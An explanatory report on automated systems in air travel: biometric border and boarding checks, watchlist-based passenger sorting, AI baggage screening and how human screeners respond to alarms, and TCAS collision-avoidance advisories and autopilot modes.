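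Border authorities could at first suspend the collection of biometric data for up to six hours when queues grew too long. That right expired on 6 September 2026. Early reports gave an average wait of 13 minutes, but two and a half hours at Prague (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*). Travel groups had asked for the flexibility to last until 2027, while the European Commission said the system had "broadly worked well" over the summer (Business Travel News Europe, *Travel groups urge EU to extend flexible EES rules until 2027*).

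A week later, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reported that officials had informally allowed nine countries to delay full checks indefinitely. Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update* lists Belgium, France and Germany among the countries that have reportedly delayed the full roll-out. If border police skip the biometric check whenever the hall is full, an impostor is more likely to get through at busy times, however accurate the software is.

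India's Digi Yatra is a phone app for domestic passengers. They prove their identity once, usually with the national identity system Aadhaar, and photograph themselves. Before each trip they send their details and boarding pass to the departure airport. Cameras then recognise them at the terminal entrance, security and boarding. The app launched in December 2022 and was in use at 24 airports by the end of 2024. Passengers who don't use it show their documents to staff.

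### Laboratory scores and airport results

Face recognition has improved a great deal. Grother's slides show large, lasting falls in false rejections between 2017 and 2026 for one developer, Rank One Computing, with the false match rate held at one in a million. But he warns that operators may keep using old algorithms. An airport still running software it bought in 2019 would not benefit from later improvements.

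IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which supplies the one-to-one matcher in TSA's scanners, announced in August that its algorithm was a top performer in NIST's latest one-to-many tests. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. A 40% cut could be from 10% to 6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%, which would affect a queue very differently. The result also doesn't give the error rate at a TSA checkpoint, where the scanner makes a one-to-one comparison and may run a different version of the software.

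NIST also simulated boarding in 2021 by testing algorithms on galleries of 420 passengers. The best algorithms correctly identified at least 99.5% of passengers. At that rate, about two passengers on a full flight would need help from an agent.

Results from real airports have been worse, often for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. In 2018 the DHS inspector general reported that a trial of the exit checks confirmed the identity of only 85% of passengers. Network connections were poor, dedicated staff were too few, and flight delays left less time for boarding. The system also had trouble matching people of certain ages and nationalities. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the exit system met its accuracy goals but missed its goal of photographing 97% of travellers, because airlines did not photograph everyone consistently.

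DHS now says that its system matches more than 98% of travellers. On a flight with 300 passengers, that could leave up to six for the gate agent to check. The figure measures how often the system recognises genuine travellers, not how often it accepts an impostor. As an average, it can also hide large differences between groups.

Those differences have been largest for false matches. In its 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. With good application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were generally higher for women than men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests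 that the training photographs were part of the cause.

The issue remains with algorithms newer than those from 2019. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* still scores them on differences by age, sex and race, in a table last updated in March 2025. It also notes that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Better lighting and cameras can therefore reduce false rejections of genuine passengers, but they will do less to prevent false matches between people whose templates are too similar.

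Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 on average but 1 in 10,000 within one group. If a stranger from that group tries to board a flight of 300 people from the same group, the gallery formula gives a 3% chance of a false match, compared with 0.3% at the average rate. Many flights carry mostly people from one or two countries, so an airport should test its threshold on its own routes as well as on a global average.

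The published EES figures don't show how accurate the system's face matching is. By April 2026, officers had registered more than 52 million entries and exits and refused entry over 27,000 times. They can refuse a traveller for many reasons, such as a missing visa, so the number of refusals is not a count of failed face checks. eu-LISA's *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* also states that its statistics cover only the border crossing points where the system was already operating.

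### Consent at the checkpoint

A right to decline is of little use to travellers who don't know about it. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US campaign group, collected travellers' accounts of TSA checkpoints for its report *Comply to Fly?*. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they had received no notice of the face scans, and some described verbal abuse or closer scrutiny when they tried to opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment*. The group was campaigning on the issue at the time, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part.

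However, the government's account supports part of the complaint. DHS acknowledges in the Federal Register that some locations may have lacked adequate signs. It also acknowledges complaints from US citizens who say that after they declined a photograph, staff sent them for further inspection or told them they couldn't board. It says CBP and airlines make every effort to avoid this and that it is working to improve the notices.

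Even with good signs, a traveller at the front of a queue has little time to decide whether to be scanned and may worry about annoying an officer who can delay them. A bipartisan Senate bill from 2025 would make a human identity check the default and let TSA scan only travellers who opt in. According to a summary of the bill from Senator Jeff Merkley, reported by The Record, TSA planned to expand face recognition to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded that the programme must stay optional.

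### Central databases and passengers' phones

Another objection is to storing the photographs, because a passenger can replace a stolen password but not a face, and an agency that holds millions of photographs may later use them for something else. TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology* says the agency doesn't keep photographs after a match, except in limited testing. CBP says it deletes US citizens' photographs within 12 hours. It requires airlines and airports to delete their copies as soon as they have sent them to CBP, and to let it audit whether they do. But DHS can keep photographs of non-citizens for up to 75 years.

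The EES normally keeps records for three years after a traveller's last exit. The European Commission's *More secure, efficient and convenient way* (2026) lists giving information to law enforcement among the system's benefits, so access extends beyond border control. Daily fingerprint checks against EU databases rose from about 17,000 to 87,000 in the system's first six months, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*.

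Digi Yatra keeps the main record on the passenger's phone, so there should be no central collection of faces to steal. The airport still receives a copy for each trip, and passengers have to trust the operators' statement that it deletes this within 24 hours of departure. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, has objected that the private foundation behind Digi Yatra is not subject to India's freedom of information law. Some passengers have also complained that airport staff enrolled them without proper consent.

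In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on airports and airlines using face recognition to speed up passenger flow. It found that storing passengers' face data could comply with EU data protection law only if passengers held the data themselves, or if they alone held the key to an encrypted central copy. The opinion did not cover border control.

A border agency has a stronger case than an airline for a central database, because it may need to detect when one person has used two identities. If each traveller's record exists only on their own phone, officials can't search for the same face under another name. An airline boarding a flight only needs to confirm that each passenger has a seat, which it can do with records on passengers' phones or a small temporary gallery.

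Deleting every photograph soon after a match protects passengers, but it also means that nobody can later check whether the match was right. TSA's exception for testing helps, provided that the tests are limited and passengers know about them.

### Impostors the agent never sees

DHS cites studies in which people compared faces better with help from a machine. At a self-boarding gate, however, the agent doesn't compare the faces that the software accepts, and has no particular reason to stop a passenger once the gate has opened.

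Suppose 100,000 passengers use such gates, and ten of them carry somebody else's passport. The software rejects nine of the ten impostors and 1% of the genuine passengers. Agents then see about 1,009 people, of whom about one in 112 is an impostor. As can happen with other alarms that are mostly false, agents may stop checking carefully, especially when they are hurrying to close the flight.

People are also worse at this task than they tend to think. White and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of photographs that showed a different person. If agents made this error at the same rate, they would let through about one of the nine impostors that the software had correctly rejected, roughly as many as the software had missed.

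Fewer false rejections would help. If the software rejected 0.1% of genuine passengers instead of 1%, about one in 12 of the people sent to an agent would be an impostor. But this would not stop the impostor whom the software accepted.

Random checks are unlikely to find one impostor among about 99,000 accepted passengers. If agents checked one in every 100, they would do about 990 extra checks and have a 1% chance of picking the impostor. An airport would learn more by sending testers through the gates with the passports of people who resemble them. If the software stopped all 300 testers in 300 independent attempts, the airport could be 95% confident that the software accepts fewer than about 1% of such impostors.

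## Choosing whom to search and clearing bags

Security staff have to decide how closely to search each passenger and their bags, and software now does much of this sorting. Before the journey, it uses names, bookings and watchlists to choose who gets lighter, standard or enhanced screening. At the airport, scanners flag some passengers and bags for a closer look and clear the rest. Officers can question a flag, but they often don't see what a scanner has cleared.

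### Sorting passengers before they arrive

In the United States, the sorting starts with a TSA programme called Secure Flight. From about 72 hours before departure, airlines send TSA each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex. Software compares these details with government watchlists, and the airline can't issue a boarding pass until it receives the result. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the lists are used to deny boarding to some people and to select others for enhanced screening, which usually means a pat-down and a search of their cabin bags. Secure Flight also selects some passengers who aren't on any list, either at random or because their details fit a rule that analysts wrote from intelligence reports.

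PreCheck selects people for lighter screening. Applicants pay a fee, give their fingerprints and let TSA check criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Those who pass get a number to add to their bookings, and Secure Flight then usually assigns them to a PreCheck lane. TSA never guarantees this, and it picks some members at random for a fuller search. Membership exceeded 20 million in 2024.

A checkpoint officer can add a search but is not supposed to waive one that Secure Flight requires. The software therefore has considerable practical authority over who gets searched, although people write the lists and rules.

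TSA screened more than 906 million passengers in 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026). If the software wrongly matched one in 100,000 of them to a watchlist, it would disrupt about 9,000 journeys a year. TSA doesn't publish the real rate and may not always have known it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported that TSA lacked timely and reliable information on all known matching errors.

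### Concentrating effort on higher risk

The argument for sorting passengers is that officers have limited time. Jacobson (2026), in *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security*, compares over-screening to opening a peanut shell with a machete. He has studied risk-based security for over 30 years, but he also helped design PreCheck, so he is defending his own work.

His argument depends on how accurate the sorting is. Suppose standard screening catches 80% of attackers, lighter screening 60% and enhanced screening 90%. Suppose also that giving 60% of passengers lighter screening and 40% enhanced screening costs the same as giving everyone standard screening. If only 10% of attackers end up in the lighter group, officers catch 87% of attackers instead of 80%. If the sorting is no better than chance, 60% of attackers end up in that group and officers catch only 72%. The two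 policies catch the same share when a third of attackers get lighter screening.

A background check gives information only about a person's past. Attackers have a reason to look harmless, so a rule that works well on ordinary criminals may work less well on them. Random searches of trusted travellers limit the damage from sorting errors and give TSA a way to measure those errors.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that the checkpoint matters much for either group. In *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), he says the most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they need to fight back. If he is right, lighter screening for most people would reduce safety only slightly. But a locked cockpit door does not protect against a bomb, which is the main thing baggage scanners are meant to detect.

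### The end of Quiet Skies

Rules that select people who are not on a watchlist are the hardest to defend, because nobody has named those people as suspects. TSA's Quiet Skies programme used travel patterns and behaviour to flag such passengers for enhanced screening and observation by air marshals, according to the House Oversight Committee (2025).

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies on 5 June 2025, saying that it cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist (The Washington Times, 2025). She also accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents. At a Senate hearing that September, Paul (2025), in *Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program*, cited Tulsi Gabbard, who noticed extra screening in mid-2024 as she became more involved in Donald Trump's campaign and who later became director of national intelligence. Bennie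 Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a statement published by the committee's Democrats that Noem was lying when she claimed the programme had been politicised.

Outsiders can't settle that dispute without seeing the rules and the records of who wrote them. The lack of a success, Noem's other complaint, is weak evidence of failure, because attackers are so rare that even a good programme might go many years without encountering one. The department's own inspector general made a stronger criticism in 2020, reporting that TSA had not developed adequate goals and measures to show whether Quiet Skies worked.

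TSA could have tested its selection rules without data on actual terrorists, because Secure Flight already selects some passengers at random and they could serve as a comparison group. If officers found prohibited items no more often on passengers selected under the rules than on those selected at random, the rules were probably adding little. The test is imperfect because most people who carry a prohibited item have forgotten about it, but it would be better than no test.

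Ending Quiet Skies removed one set of rules and the surveillance that went with it, but most of the sorting of passengers continues, including watchlist matching under Secure Flight.

### European booking data and the 2022 ruling

EU countries use booking data more for police work than for assigning passengers to security lanes. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send each country's passenger information unit the passenger name record (PNR), which includes the itinerary, contact details and payment method. The unit's software compares the records with databases and with criteria officials set in advance, to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive forbids units to process data that reveal race, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, and requires a person to review every match, as the European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger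 Name Record Directive* explains.

The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of these rules. In June 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) limits the powers to what is strictly necessary. For example, a country may not collect data on flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

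The Court also barred units from using self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the Court's concern that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the passenger can't challenge it effectively in court.

It is unclear how much machine learning this prohibits. If a unit trains a neural network on past cases, has experts approve it and then freezes it, the network can no longer change its own criteria, so it seems to fall outside the wording of the ban. But a frozen network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so the Court's concern about opacity still applies. A unit could more safely use machine learning to suggest rules, such as one that combines route and booking time, which officials would then test,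 write down and adopt as fixed criteria. Even then, officials would need to understand why a rule worked, because they might have to defend it to a judge.

Human review matters a great deal in this system because the software is often wrong. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the software had identified. If the matches had been final, those people would have faced further examination by mistake. The judgment therefore requires clear and precise rules for the review, and requires the authorities to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

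Human review is more likely to be useful here than in many other airport jobs. Reviewers can consult information that the software did not use, and they see enough false matches to know that they can't accept its output blindly. But they see only matches, so they can't catch a dangerous passenger who doesn't match the criteria.

### Redress and unequal treatment

In the United States, a passenger whom software wrongly selects can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. If the software confused the passenger with someone who has a similar name, the department can issue a redress number, which the passenger adds to future bookings so that Secure Flight can tell the two people apart.

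This helps less when the software correctly matches someone to an entry that should not exist. In 2004 an FBI agent mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on the No Fly List by filling in a form the wrong way round. Police detained her at San Francisco airport the following January. In 2014, after years of litigation, a judge ruled on the error and ordered the government to correct its records. The matching software had worked as designed, and a more accurate version would also have matched her to the list.

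Since 2015 the US government has told citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the No Fly List if they apply for redress after being refused boarding. It sometimes adds an unclassified summary of the reasons. In 2024 the Supreme Court let one citizen, Yonas Fikre, continue his lawsuit even though the government had taken him off the list, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Passengers selected by a secret rule have no list entry to correct, and the rule may select them again on their next trip.

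Unequal treatment is hard to detect for a similar reason. The EU Court prohibits criteria that discriminate, even indirectly. A neutral-looking rule about routes could do this if most passengers on those routes belong to one ethnic group. But a unit that isn't allowed to process data on ethnicity can't easily check whether its rules have this effect. An outside researcher could survey a sample of the people officials stopped and compare them with other passengers on the same flights.

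The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that TSA did not collect data on which passengers officers referred for additional screening. TSA therefore couldn't tell how far its practices complied with its own rules against discrimination. Complaints can't replace this data, because many people never complain, and those who do rarely know how officers treated other passengers.

### Checked bags that nobody sees

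A computed tomography (CT) scanner X-rays a bag from many angles and combines the measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Software separates the picture into objects, estimates what each is made of and raises an alarm if the material resembles an explosive closely enough. *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems* uses the term "explosives detection system" for X-ray equipment that does this automatically.

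Such systems are standard for checked baggage, according to the Swiss research centre CASRA. In a typical arrangement, a conveyor carries each bag through the scanner and on to the aircraft unless there is an alarm. If there is, an officer looks at the image and either clears the bag or sends it to colleagues, who test it for traces of explosive or open it.

TSA screened 480 million checked bags in 2025. The percentage that scanners flagged isn't public, but if it was 15%, officers looked at 72 million images and the other 408 million bags flew without anybody looking inside them. Whatever the percentage, the scanner alone clears the bags it doesn't flag, and an officer decides on the rest with the scanner's result as advice.

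EASA's scale for AI in aviation captures the difference between flagging and clearing well, though it doesn't govern baggage screening. A flag that draws an officer's attention resembles Level 1A, in which the person keeps full authority, while a clearance resembles Level 3B, in which no end user is involved. The same program produces both, so it would be Level 3B under EASA's rule of classifying a system by its highest level.

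Automatic clearance also lets officers act on a scan in a different place from where it was made. *Airline security in the cloud* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a system, developed partly by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that analyses scans of checked bags while their owners are flying to the United States. Before the aircraft landed, officers would know which bags they wanted to examine. The aim is to spare passengers a queue when they change planes.

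### Body scanners without a body image

When TSA began installing body scanners widely in 2010, an officer in a separate room examined an image of each passenger's body and told a colleague at the checkpoint whether to search the passenger. Many travellers objected to a stranger seeing them as if undressed, and in 2012 Congress required software that made these images unnecessary. TSA withdrew one manufacturer's machines in 2013 because the company couldn't supply the software in time.

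The remaining scanners show the same plain outline for every passenger. If the software detects something unusual, it marks the area on the outline, and an officer pats down that part of the passenger's body. If it detects nothing, the passenger walks on. The change solved most of the privacy problem and moved the first decision from a person to a machine. The officer can still order a search for other reasons but no longer has an image to interpret.

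Early automatic scanners produced many false alarms. ProPublica reported in 2011 that 54% of passengers in a German trial had set one off. That figure is too old to describe current machines, and newer rates for body scanners don't appear to be public. False alarms can also affect some groups more than others. The US software originally compared each passenger with a male or female pattern, which an officer chose based on the passenger's appearance. Transgender passengers reported frequent alarms and intrusive searches. TSA announced in 2022 that it would replace this software with a version that did not depend on the officer's choice.

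### Alarm-only screening of cabin bags

At most checkpoints, an officer still looks at an image of every cabin bag. Software that detects explosives by their material may help, but finding guns, knives and other weapons requires software that recognises shapes. Developers train neural networks to recognise these shapes using hundreds or thousands of images of each type of item. The industry calls this software an automated prohibited items detection system, or APIDS.

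With both kinds of software, an airport could treat cabin bags like checked ones and show officers only the images with an alarm. TSA screened 2.1 billion cabin bags in 2025. At ten seconds per image, looking at them all takes about 5.8 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 2,900 full-time officers, and the software could save much of this time. CT scanners also let passengers leave laptops and liquids in their bags (Berg, 2026, *TSA's New Security Scanners Could Mean Stricter Carry-On Size Limits*).

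Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, says it tested AI bag screening on a small scale in 2023. The European Commission (2023) amended its detailed security rules that year to cover the software. Passenger Terminal Today reported that the Dutch authorities approved a system from the equipment maker Smiths Detection in October 2024, after tests by the research organisation TNO. They approved one from the software company SeeTrue in April 2025.

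Approval across Europe followed in 2026, when the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that coordinates equipment tests, certified SeeTrue's software in January and Smiths Detection's in April. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the second approval covers alarm-only screening, in which operators don't routinely view images. The approval permits airports to work this way but doesn't show how many do.

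The public list from ECAC (2026) named only these two developers in July. Each entry specifies the scanner, the algorithm version and the trays that hold passengers' bags. This is sensible for learned software, because a new version may miss things that the old one found. According to the list, officials accepted a configuration change to the Smiths system in May after judging that it did not affect detection.

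The United States has moved more cautiously, at least in public. SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that its software had received TSA certification for one model of CT scanner. The company had first installed it in PreCheck lanes at Indianapolis airport for the Indianapolis 500, then at several airports serving World Cup cities. According to the announcement, the software shows its results to the scanner's operator, which sounds like decision support. The announcement includes no detection rates or results from either event.

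### Published detection and false alarm rates

The best public figures for explosives detection in cabin bags come from research papers. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) cite detection rates of 75–90% and false alarm rates of 6–20% for scanners that X-ray bags from several angles. They expect CT scanners to do better, with detection rates of 80% or more and false alarm rates of 5% or less.

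CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), funded by the Swiss aviation authority, surveyed ten suppliers of systems that detect guns, knives and similar items. Some gave no figures. Those that reported detection rates claimed to detect more than 80% of almost every type of item, and often more than 90%. They reported false alarm rates from almost zero to 10%, averaging below 5%. CASRA warns that the rates are not comparable because the suppliers used different test items. The rates are also the suppliers' own claims and predate the current certification tests.

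An alarm-only checkpoint needs both kinds of software to clear a bag, so their false alarms add up. If one wrongly flags 6% of harmless bags, the other wrongly flags 5%, and their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − (0.94 × 0.95) = 10.7%

In a year with 2.1 billion cabin bags, that would be about 225 million alarms, or 616,000 a day, nearly all on harmless bags.

### What screeners do with alarms

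Experiments with professional screeners show that people often make poor use of these alarms. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared three arrangements at two airports. Screeners worked without automation, saw alarms they could dismiss, or had every flagged bag sent automatically for a further search. Sending flagged bags automatically gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained most from automation, while experienced ones found complete bombs well without it.

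The false alarm rate affects how screeners respond to alarms. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 screeners with detection systems of varying reliability. When the system wrongly flagged 20% of harmless bags and only about three in ten alarms were true, screeners ignored around half of the true alarms on difficult images.

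In a later experiment, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, 2022) gave 100 screeners up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images. For two of the three groups, a simulated system flagged 75% of the explosives and 9% of the other images. One of these groups saw easier images than the other. The researchers told the screeners how reliable the system was and let them practise with it first.

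Screeners correctly dismissed 87% of the false alarms on the easier images and 92% on the harder ones, but they also dismissed 42% and 54% of the true alarms. They missed 60% of the explosives that the system had not flagged on the easier images and 82% on the harder ones.

These results make it possible to estimate how different arrangements would have performed. Let *d* be the share of explosives that the machine flags, *k* the share of true alarms that screeners act on, and *h* the share of unflagged explosives that they find for themselves. If screeners view every image and may dismiss alarms, the share found is

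*dk* + (1 − *d*)*h*

For the easier images, this is 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 54%. The table assumes that a physical search always finds the explosive and that screeners behave the same way in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners view every image and may dismiss alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Screeners view only flagged images and may dismiss alarms | 44% | 35% |
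| Staff search every flagged bag, and nobody views the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Staff search every flagged bag, and screeners view the rest | 85% | 80% |

The worst arrangement is alarm-only viewing in which the screener can dismiss an alarm from the image alone. It misses the explosives that the machine misses and many that the machine finds. Screeners with fewer images to judge might take more care over each, which would narrow the gap with other arrangements, but the calculation is still a good reason for airports to search flagged bags physically.

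The experiment probably makes screeners look worse than they generally are, because its explosives were unusually difficult to recognise. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, which analysed data from 99 screeners, the simulated system again flagged 75% of explosives, but screeners and system together found 90–93%. Even if the screeners acted on every true alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the explosives that the system missed, which a checkpoint relying on alarms alone would have let through.

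That experiment also tested alarms that marked the wrong part of an image. The share of knives that screeners found was about 8 percentage points lower than when false alarms appeared only on harmless bags, possibly because the mark drew their attention away or led them to stop looking. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag for a further search while screeners continue to inspect the images themselves. This arrangement, the last in the table, is the most expensive.

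Better machines weaken the case for paying people to look at every image. If software flags 95% of threats and screeners find 40% of the rest, having screeners view unflagged images raises detection from 95% to 97%. This removes two-fifths of the remaining misses, but it is a small gain for millions of hours of work. Airports might improve safety more by spending the same hours on random searches, or on searching flagged bags more thoroughly. They need to know the real detection rates to choose well between these options.

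All four experiments used simulated alarms and contained far more threats than a real checkpoint. They also come from overlapping Swiss research teams, so studies by other groups would be useful. Less is known about screeners who work with newer software that detects guns and knives. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of whether screeners look less carefully when the software helps them, but CASRA had not yet analysed the data then.

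Because real threats are rare, airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of weapons and bombs into the images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get and lets airports measure screeners' performance. At an alarm-only checkpoint, screeners would no longer see ordinary unflagged images on the job, so they would need to practise on them in training.

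### Secret detection rates and public scrutiny

Governments keep the detection rates of equipment in service secret because a list of what each scanner misses would help an attacker choose an item, an airport or a method. The EU leaves many of its detailed performance standards out of the published regulation, and US law restricts similar information. The public can therefore learn from the ECAC list that a system passed, but not what it had to achieve.

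This secrecy makes it difficult to judge whether a new arrangement is safer than the old one. The companies that sell the software and the agencies that buy it know the most about it, and both have reasons to present it favourably. Leaks have sometimes supplied the missing information. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, and the department reassigned TSA's acting head the same day. The tests covered staff, procedures and equipment together, so the result was not a detection rate for any machine, but the leak revealed a failure the public had no other way to learn about.

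More recently, the department's inspector general tested checkpoints again and found serious vulnerabilities. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA leadership that was supposed to fix the problem. Noem had told lawmakers under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations. In early March, about four months after issuing his report, the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

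Withholding the finding from the public may well have been right, but withholding it from TSA, which runs the checkpoints, is much harder to justify because the agency can't correct a weakness it isn't allowed to know about.

Officials could publish more without describing any weakness. False alarm rates by airport and type of passenger would show who is most often searched unnecessarily, though officials might need to delay or group the figures to avoid revealing how sensitive a scanner was. An inspector general could report how many recommendations an agency had completed and how long it took. Before an airport stopped having staff view unflagged cabin bags, independent testers with security clearance could send the same test items through screening with and without this step, then publish only whether detection rose or fell.

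## Systems that command or replace the pilot

Airport staff have time to test or open a bag when a scanner raises an alarm, but pilots about to collide with another aircraft have less than a minute to act. Engineers have therefore built cockpit systems that issue orders, and others that move the controls themselves. The most widely used system that issues orders is TCAS, whose resolution advisories allow pilots to depart from a controller's clearance.

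### How TCAS chooses an instruction

TCAS II, the version on airliners, works independently of controllers. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their identity and height. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program turns this data into an instruction.

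The collision avoidance system TCAS II projects the flight paths of its own aircraft and a nearby aircraft in straight lines. If the time to their closest approach and the predicted distance at that point are both below set limits, it issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

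TCAS chooses a direction by comparing a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilots take five seconds to react, and picking whichever leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that leaves the required distance. Suppose an aircraft is climbing, down is the better direction and the required distance is 400 feet. If levelling off would leave only 300 feet but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave 450, TCAS instructs the pilots to descend at 1,500, even though descending at 2,500 would leave more.

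If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate. The one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second unit must then choose an instruction in the opposite direction.

This coordination is the main reason why pilots must follow an advisory even against a controller. A controller who orders a descent is working from a radar picture several seconds old and may not know that the other aircraft is already descending on its own advisory. In its guidance, the FAA tells pilots to respond immediately even if the advisory conflicts with the controller's instructions, according to NTSB (2026), the US accident investigation agency. The crew must then notify the controller, according to IATA, the airlines' trade association. Once the controller knows, they must stop giving that aircraft instructions to keep it apart from others.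 Until then, the crew may be getting instructions from both the controller and TCAS.

### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two positions while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the system that should have warned of the conflict. About 43 seconds before the aircraft collided, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

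The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing about the advisories. The Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and missed the message. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Either rule would probably have kept them apart, but the crews followed different ones. The Tupolev operator's manual described controllers' instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an addition. German investigators found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

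The danger was already known from January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, made it explicit that TCAS advisories take priority over controllers' instructions. This makes more sense than the reverse, because by the time TCAS issues an advisory, the controller has usually failed to keep the aircraft safely apart.

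The accident also exposed a weakness in the software, which calculated its advisories on the assumption that both crews would follow them. Engineers later improved its ability to reverse an advisory when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

### How often pilots comply

Even with clearer rules, pilots do not always comply. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. After eight seconds, pilots were correctly following 38% of the advisories that could be assessed. In another 34%, the aircraft appeared to be moving opposite to the direction TCAS required.

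The eight-second test is too strict, though. Pilots in level flight who are told to descend have five seconds to react, and then need another 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate at the expected acceleration. A pilot who correctly follows the instruction but takes the full five seconds to react therefore misses the limit by 0.1 seconds. When Michalski and Drozdowski allowed for this, they counted 55% as following the advisory and another 31% as responding in the right direction but too weakly. They suspect that the first method overcounted opposite responses.

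Pilots correctly followed instructions to climb or descend in at most about a third of cases by either method. Airline pilots did better than military, cargo and business jet crews. The study did not investigate the reasons, but lack of practice may be one. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 initial advisories, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might get one about every nine years.

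A poor response by one crew removes much of the protection TCAS gives. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. In two weeks of airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was not operating on 1.4% of flights and was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories on another 0.6%.

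### Autopilots that fly the advisory

When TCAS commands a manoeuvre, the usual procedure is for pilots to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies it for them. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the aircraft begins to change its vertical speed within three to five seconds and returns towards its selected height when the danger has passed. The pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time, but if they do nothing, the aircraft follows the TCAS command.

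Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of the advisories in more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. This shows that pilots accept the function, but it doesn't show how well the aircraft flew the manoeuvres. Still, an autopilot that always starts on time and at the right rate would remove the most common errors in the radar study. All A350s and A380s have the function, but in September 2021 only about a third of A320-family aircraft and A330s had it switched on. Many of the others already had the necessary equipment.

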